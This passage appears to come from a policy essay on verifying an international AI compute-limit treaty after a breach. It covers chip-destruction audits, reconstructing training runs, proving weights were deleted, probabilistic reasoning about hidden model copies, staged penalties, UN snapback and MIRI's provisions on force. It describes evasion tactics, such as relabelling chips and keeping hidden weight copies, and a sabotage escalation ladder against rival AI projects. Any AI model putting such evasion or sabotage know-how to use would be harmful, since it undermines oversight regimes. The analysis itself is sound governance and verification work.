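The South African method works best for chips. The verifier can check State A's purchase records against the register and the chips still on site. If 500 are missing, State A has to show that the shredding firm received those particular chips, whether working or broken.

Inspectors should first ask the firm for the debris. If each chip and its module together weigh 2 kilograms, 500 of them should leave about a tonne of scrap. If the firm's weighing slip records only 800 kilograms, about 100 chips are unaccounted for. State A could add other electronics to make up the weight, so inspectors would also need to identify pieces of AI processors and their memory. Photographs of serial numbers would help link the debris to the register, but State A could have photographed the labels and then moved them to other chips.

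Electricity readings provide a weaker check. Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so removing 500 working chips would lower the site's maximum demand by about 0.7 megawatts. But the same drop would occur if State A had moved the chips to another building. If the chips were already dead, there might be no visible drop.

If the debris is gone, the verifier should count the chips as working, as MIRI's draft does until the agency certifies their destruction. The missing chips would be a serious gap, because 500 H100s could reach the cap in about two months. State A could offset this gap by keeping fewer known chips. For example, under the earlier offer to keep 1,000, it could keep 500 and count the 500 missing ones against the rest of its allowance. This would hurt an honest operator with poor records, but it would avoid a dispute over evidence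 that nobody can recover.

### Reconstructing a run without the model

A training run leaves several indirect records, including its electricity use. State A's 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, including cooling, so 64 hours of training would use around 900 megawatt-hours. The 15-day run that State B suspects would use about 4,900 megawatt-hours. If the power company's readings show only 900 for the whole period, State A could not have done the suspected run on that cluster with metered power. If they show 4,900, State A has to explain what else the chips were doing.

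Low readings would not prove that State A stayed below the cap. At their theoretical peak, 10,000 H100s could perform 2.3e24 FLOP in 64 hours, more than twice the limit. The verifier needs training logs for a closer estimate. If the logs describe a model with 20 billion weights that processed 7.6 trillion tokens, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives 9.1e23 FLOP. Inspectors can run the declared code on similar chips for a few minutes to see whether the logged speed is realistic.

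Surviving checkpoints would provide better evidence, because the verifier could repeat the training between them. If State A has deleted them all, the hashes it handed over earlier lose most of their value, because a rerun won't reproduce the same files exactly.

The verifier could still rerun the first hour of training from the declared data, code and random starting weights, then compare the model's progress with the log. This would take about four days on a trusted cluster of 100 H100s. A match would make the start of the log more believable, but State A might have kept training after hour 64, when it says it stopped. The verifier would therefore learn more from the electricity readings and job records for the following days than from rerunning the beginning again.

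A state that wants to delete a model can avoid part of this difficulty by keeping two successive checkpoints from the first hours of training under joint seal. These checkpoints would have had far less training than the finished model, but the verifier could still rerun the segment of the real training run between them.

### Weights leave nothing to count

Deleting model weights leaves no physical remains for a verifier to measure, and copying them leaves the original intact. State A can show that it once had ten copies and deleted ten, but there might have been an eleventh, and the verifier has no equation comparable to the uranium balance for detecting it.

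Storage logs can record deletion commands, and they are more convincing if an outside network company also kept logs. If State A destroyed an encryption key, a record from the device that held it could support the claimed date of destruction. All of this evidence comes from places that someone chose to monitor.

Forensic specialists may also find pieces of the weights in spare blocks on a flash drive. Like the bomb fragments at Al Aziziyah, these would be partial evidence. They could confirm that the drive had held the file, but not that every copy was gone. The drives should stay untouched until this examination is finished. A secure-erasure proof would show only that the drives are empty afterwards, and filling them with random data for the proof might destroy the last fragments.

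Interviews are therefore especially important for weights. The verifier should ask the engineers separately who ordered the deletion, which backups they erased and whether anyone had taken a copy home. It should also look for people outside the model team who maintained backups. State A could help by promising not to punish staff who correct an earlier statement, because an engineer who kept a copy without permission would otherwise have a strong reason to say nothing.

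### Records for a state that has already deleted

The most useful records are those that someone outside State A's laboratory also holds, because State A would need that person's help to change both copies. State A should collect the following records and stop any automatic deletion of them.

| Record | Who may hold a separate copy | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Dated order to delete or scrap, with the names of those involved | A ministry, auditor or outside lawyer | When State A made the decision, and why |
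| Electricity readings at the shortest available interval | The power company | The most computing the site could have done |
| Job records showing chips, start times and end times | A cloud provider or cluster contractor | When each declared run started and stopped |
| Training log, code, data and settings | An outside service that tracks experiments | The size of the run |
| Surviving checkpoints and all earlier hashes | A backup company or the verifier | Whether part of the declared training can be repeated |
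| Storage, backup and network logs | A backup company or network carrier | Which copies people made and deleted |
| Record of key destruction | The operator of the key device | When State A lost access to known encrypted copies |
| Chip invoices, serial numbers and fault reports | The manufacturer or seller | How many chips State A owned |
| Shredding receipts, weights, photographs and debris | The shredding firm | How many chips State A destroyed |
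| Staff lists, shift schedules and contact details | Contractors or a tax office | Whom to interview |

The verifier should state in writing which records would settle each question. UNMOVIC did this for 29 groups of unresolved issues in Iraq, listing what Iraq could do about each. It did so partly to protect Iraq from new demands once Iraq had met the old ones. The verifier still needs some flexibility, because one document may contradict another or lead to an undeclared site.

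State A should also explain any missing records. A policy of deleting logs after 30 days would be believable if other projects followed it. The verifier should be much more suspicious of the explanation if State A deleted only the logs of the suspected run. The verifier should also check old versions of the policy, since State A might have written it after the inquiry began.

With good records, State A's claims would fare quite differently:

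| State A's claim | Evidence that could support it | What the verifier could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected 5e24 FLOP run did not happen on this cluster | Low electricity readings from the power company, and no sign of generators | Probably true |
| The run stopped below 1e24 FLOP | Job records, a realistic training speed and a successful rerun from checkpoints | Probably true if the records agree, but uncertain if every checkpoint is gone |
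| The firm destroyed 500 chips | Matching serial numbers and enough identifiable debris | True within the error of the count |
| The engineers deleted the weights from these drives | Storage logs, examination of the drives and consistent interviews | Probably true for the listed drives |
| No copy survives anywhere | Interviews, and logs that show no unexplained copying | Cannot be confirmed |
| State A deleted the model for ordinary reasons | An order from before the inquiry, and the same treatment of other models | Plausible, though the verifier can't know State A's full motives |

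The date of the deletion could change several of these conclusions. If State A deleted the model months before anyone suspected it, poor records might be ordinary carelessness. If it deleted the model the day after State B's inquiry, it would have destroyed evidence it knew State B wanted to see. The verifier could then give State A less benefit of the doubt about the size of the run, even if all the deletion records were genuine.

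## Deciding whether compliance is restored, and what follows if it is not

State A has deleted its model, and the verifier has searched for hidden copies and found none. The verifier still can't rule out a hidden copy, but it has to decide whether State A may have its chips back.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the verifier starts with a 30 percent belief that State A kept a copy. Its search would find an existing copy 60 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, 30 would involve a copy, of which the search would find 18 and miss 12. The other 70 searches would also find nothing, because there was nothing to find. That makes 82 empty searches, and 12 of them, or about 15 percent, would have missed a real copy. The general formula is:

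remaining chance = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

p is the believed chance, before the search, that a copy exists, and d is the chance that the search would find a copy if there is one. The formula assumes that the search never reports a copy that doesn't exist. The table gives the chance that a copy remains for other values of p and d.

| Belief before the search | Search finds 20 percent of copies | Search finds 60 percent | Search finds 90 percent |
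|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent | 15 percent | 4 percent |
| 60 percent | 55 percent | 38 percent | 13 percent |

Two honest states can therefore disagree after the same search. A state friendly to State A that started with a belief of 10 percent would be at 4 percent, while State B, starting at 60, would be at 38. Nobody can measure the starting belief, but the verifier can have several analysts write down their estimates and reasons before the search, so that they can't adjust them afterwards to suit the result.

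The verifier can estimate how good its search is by having a separate team hide 20 dummy files in a similar data centre. If the searchers found 12, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 60 percent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. The chance that a copy remains would then be between 8 and 22 percent. State A would probably hide a real copy more carefully than the team hid the dummies.

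A second search of equal quality would lower the 15 percent to 6, if it could find copies the first one missed. If the copy is in a safe at an engineer's home, searching the data centre again won't help. The verifier would do better to try a different method, such as interviewing the engineer's colleagues.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Whether 15 percent is low enough depends on what the hidden copy could do. Suppose that keeping 9,000 of State A's chips idle for another year would halve the expected harm from a copy. The extra year costs about $158 million, so it is worth the money if the chance of a copy is greater than:

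cost of the extra year / (0.5 × harm from a copy)

If a copy would do $1 billion of harm, the break-even point is about 32 percent, and the verifier should return the chips. If it would do $10 billion, the break-even point is about 3 percent, and the chips should stay idle. At $100 billion the break-even point is 0.3 percent, and no realistic search could lower a starting belief of 30 percent that far.

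A hidden copy might do little harm in this case. State A's forbidden run was about as large as the run that trained gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, so a copy of a similar general-purpose model would add little to what anyone can already download. But a model trained specifically to design pathogens could be far more dangerous, even if the training run were no larger. If the parties think a copy could kill millions of people, they should expect never to close the case completely and should put more effort into permanent controls on chips.

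State A, the suspect, would choose a generous limit on the chance of a copy, and State B, the accuser, would choose a strict one, so neither should set the limit during the dispute. The agreement could set limits in advance for several classes of model. The verifier's technical staff would estimate the chance of a copy. The council, with State A and State B not voting, would decide which class applied, because technical staff have no special authority to decide how much risk other countries should bear.

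### Who has to prove what

At 15 percent, neither state can prove whether a copy exists, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Because State A has already broken the agreement, a fair rule would require it to show that the risk is below the agreed limit before it gets permissions back. State B should have to prove any new breach before it imposes a new penalty.

International courts ask for strong evidence when the accusation is serious. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required evidence that was "fully conclusive". The court has made some allowance for a state that cannot inspect the place where the evidence is. The *Corfu Channel* case, decided in 1949, arose after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more on circumstantial evidence, though the inferences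 had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

An AI agreement could require stronger evidence for more severe responses. Specific grounds for suspicion might be enough for more monitoring, sanctions might require that a breach be clearly more likely than not, and an attack should require near certainty based on several independent sources. The web draft from If Anyone Builds It makes no such distinction, requiring "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before measures that include military force. It also sets no standard of proof for the council's finding of a violation.

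### Terms for closing the case

State A doesn't have to get everything back at once. The verifier could return its permissions in stages, keeping the riskiest until last.

| Time after deletion | What State A may do | Condition for reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Use 1,000 monitored chips, with a cap of 5e23 FLOP | The search finds no copy |
| Next six months | Use 3,000 chips under the same cap | The power readings and declared work agree |
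| From 18 months | Use all 10,000 chips under the same cap | A second round of interviews raises no serious doubts |
| From three years | Train up to the ordinary cap of 1e24 FLOP | Re-execution confirms a sample of its training runs |
| After probation | Return to ordinary monitoring | The chance of a copy is below the agreed limit |

With 3,000 chips, State A would need almost ten days to reach 1e24 FLOP, which leaves time for a challenge inspection if the council approves it quickly. With all 10,000 chips, it would need only three days, so the verifier should have continuous monitoring in place before the third stage.

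If no copy comes to light during the probation period, that is also evidence that none exists. Suppose an existing copy would have a 20 percent chance of being discovered each year, through a whistleblower or because State A used it. The 15 percent chance that a copy exists would fall to 12 percent after one year without a discovery and 8 percent after three. It would fall below 5 percent after six years and below 1 percent after 13. The 20 percent figure is a guess, and an unused copy might have almost no chance of being discovered. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let obligations end at different times. Its limit on the number of centrifuges was due to last ten years, while monitoring of uranium ore concentrate was due to last 25.

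During probation, State A should have to report any new evidence within a few days, even if it is embarrassing. If an administrator finds a forgotten backup and State A reports it at once and hands it over, the verifier should treat this as a correction to the remedy. Concealing the backup should count as a new breach. State B should also have to report relevant evidence, including evidence that helps State A. It must be possible to reopen a closed case, because new evidence can change the assessment considerably. For example, if the chance that a copy exists is 15 percent, an intelligence report that is four times as likely to appear if there is a copy as if there is none would raise it to 41 percent.

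The penalty for a false remedy should take effect without a new negotiation. State A could store its 9,000 idle chips, worth about $281 million, in a third country and agree to forfeit them if the verifier finds a copy that State A knew about. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that their proposed Executive Council could disable remotely when it can't verify compliance. Disabling chips this way would be quick, but a mistake or a stolen key could shut down lawful services. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce penalties, for example by requiring several parties to approve their use.

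### Whether lenient terms encourage confession

State A is more likely to admit a breach if admitting it costs less than hiding it. Suppose the full penalty is $1 billion and State A thinks it has a 30 percent chance of getting caught. Hiding the breach then has an expected cost of $300 million, so confessing has to cost less than that. But lenient terms can encourage breaches. If the breach is worth $250 million to State A, the expected penalty of $300 million should deter it. If State A can confess, keep the gain and pay only $200 million, it makes a net gain of $50 million.

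State B can avoid most of this problem by offering State A a lighter punishment, such as no sanctions or a shorter probation, while still requiring it to delete the model and give up any head start. This offer should be open only until State B starts asking questions, and the terms should be harsher for a second breach.

Evidence from business regulation mostly favours leniency. From 1993, the US Justice Department guaranteed immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62 percent and lowered the formation rate by 59 percent. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that American companies that reported their own environmental violations and promised to police themselves later complied better.

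The comparison with cartels is weak in one respect, because each member of a cartel worries that another will confess first, whereas State A may have no partner. It might worry instead that its own engineers will report the breach, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

The record in arms control is mixed. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated some plutonium. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, and no later violation has become public. Libya gave up its chemical weapons programme from 2003 in return for better relations and relief from sanctions. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared shells filled with mustard agent that he had hidden. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and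 a promise of new reactors, but later built a plant to enrich uranium. These cases suggest that good terms can persuade a state to negotiate, but that the verifier should check what a state confesses as carefully as it would check a denial.

### Lawful responses to a failed or refused remedy

If State A refuses a remedy, State B can start with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as denying visas or ending voluntary research cooperation. It can also try to suspend the agreement for material breach, though this would free State A from the cap as well.

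A countermeasure goes further. State B breaks one of its own obligations to State A, and the law excuses this because State A broke the law first. For example, State B might hold back chip-making equipment that it had promised under a trade agreement. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set strict limits:

- State B must aim to make State A comply, not to punish it, and must stop once State A has complied.
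- The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- State B must first call on State A to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice.
- It may not threaten or use force, or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must keep following any dispute procedure that applies between the two states.

State B also takes any countermeasure at its own risk, because the countermeasure is itself a breach if State A had not broken the agreement. A 15 percent chance of a hidden copy is therefore a poor basis for a countermeasure. State B has a much stronger case if State A has plainly refused an inspection it was obliged to accept.

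If States C and D also belong to the agreement, State B would breach its duty to them by exceeding the cap in return, and State A's breach would not excuse this. Destroying State A's chips with a cyberattack would be hard to justify as a countermeasure because it could not be reversed, and it might count as a use of force if it did enough physical damage.

States can impose many economic sanctions on their own. The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, so the United States and China could each block sanctions against themselves.

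### How UN sanctions on Iran returned

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to get around that veto. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describe the early steps. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, sets out the later ones.

1. A participant takes its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to settle it.
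2. Any participant can then refer the dispute to foreign ministers for another 15 days. An advisory board with one independent member may give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission has up to five days to consider the opinion.
4. If the dispute continues, the complaining participant may notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief.

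Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in step 5, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop this. But the procedure takes 65 days if each step uses its full time, which is long enough for State A to complete its forbidden run four times. It can also take much longer. Britain, France and Germany opened a complaint on 14 January 2020, and by 4 February the talks no longer had a deadline, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

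The three European states notified the Council in August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected continuing the sanctions relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to put off the decision until April 2026 failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

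Russia, China and Iran say that this had no legal effect. In a joint letter of 18 October, summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2025), they argued that the Europeans had stopped carrying out their own commitments and had not exhausted the dispute steps. For example, the Europeans had kept some sanctions that were due to end in October 2023 under the deal. Russia and China also hold that all the UN sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire.

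France denied violating the Iran nuclear deal when the Security Council debated the question in March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The Europeans can also cite their 2020 complaint as an attempt to use the deal's dispute steps. Eleven of the fifteen Council members voted to hold the debate over Russian and Chinese objections, which suggests that most accept the sanctions or are at least willing to discuss them. No international court has settled the matter.

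Enforcement of the UN sanctions on Iran has suffered. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, and that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reported that France might set up a monitoring team with Germany, Britain and the United States instead.

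An AI agreement with automatic penalties should therefore specify who may trigger them, and whether a state that is itself accused of a breach may still do so. At the start, its members should also appoint people to monitor the penalties, for terms that no single member can cut short.

### Penalties and force in MIRI's drafts

In MIRI's web draft, the council can recommend Protective Actions under article XII if monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions aren't enough. These actions range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters during that time, and other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards.

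Under Article XII, any party may act without the council's approval on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. The web draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so credible evidence of State A's 5e24 FLOP run might be enough. It is less clear whether keeping a hidden copy of the finished model would qualify, since that involves no training.

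The action must be necessary and proportionate. Sanctions and other peaceful measures must come first, except in emergencies. As soon as security allows, the acting state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It must stop acting once the agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, or once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state that misused the article.

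One objection is that states could attack on bad evidence. Iraq's missing weapons records looked like concealment in 2003, and a later review cannot undo an airstrike. Scher and colleagues reply that their short deadlines should let parties wait for a ruling before acting, and that explicit rules make abuse easier to recognise. But the drafts set no deadline for the council's decision, and the emergency exception lets a state decide for itself that it can't wait.

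Force could also start a war. The drafters answer that deterrence is central to the agreement, and that states are less likely to take risks if they know the consequences in advance. They stress that force must be a last resort and remain limited. A promise not to retaliate might restrain a small state, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been bombed could easily ignore it. Force can also damage verification, as the 2025 strikes on Iran did. Scher and colleagues cite those strikes as a precedent, along with the 1998 bombing of Iraq, after which Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

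The legal basis for using force is also weak. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept force against an imminent attack, but training a model is far from that. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, and states outside the agreement have not consented to its rules. Scher and colleagues respond that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the limits. That is a reasonable prediction about powerful states, but it does not make their actions lawful.

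The MIRI Technical Governance Team defends a similar escalation against states that never join, starting with sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a state that pursues dangerous technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, so its case is a poor precedent for an agreement meant to prevent even one superintelligence. The team's stronger argument is that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips.

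### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotage can restrain states without a treaty. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project, because it would threaten them whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

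Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. The last steps are physical attacks on those sites and wider hostilities. They think defending against such attacks would be too difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

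MAIM would do little about State A's possible hidden copy, because State B can't sabotage a drive whose location it doesn't know. The threat of sabotage is more relevant if State A refuses to halt a large run, since State B can disrupt a cluster that it can see. Even then, State B would have to notice the run and act within days, and an attack might be out of proportion to a modest breach of the cap.

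State B could also misjudge what it sees and attack a data centre that only serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether the project complies. These proposals would require much of the same verification as a treaty.

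Covert sabotage also complicates verification. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to disguise an attack. For the same reason, State A might blame State B for ordinary chip failures. If State B had secretly corrupted the run, a verifier who re-executed part of it might get a different result and wrongly accuse State A of forging its records. A state that wants to use re-execution as evidence should therefore not tamper with training it may later have to check.

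To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, develop cyberattacks as an alternative to bombing, and build data centres far from cities. Explaining the ladders might prevent some misunderstandings, but a state can't be sure its rival will agree on which attacks are limited. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they say states should use it to build up transparency and verification. For State A and State B, sabotage would be a dangerous substitute for an agreed remedy, because it could stop a training run without giving either side a way to close the case.
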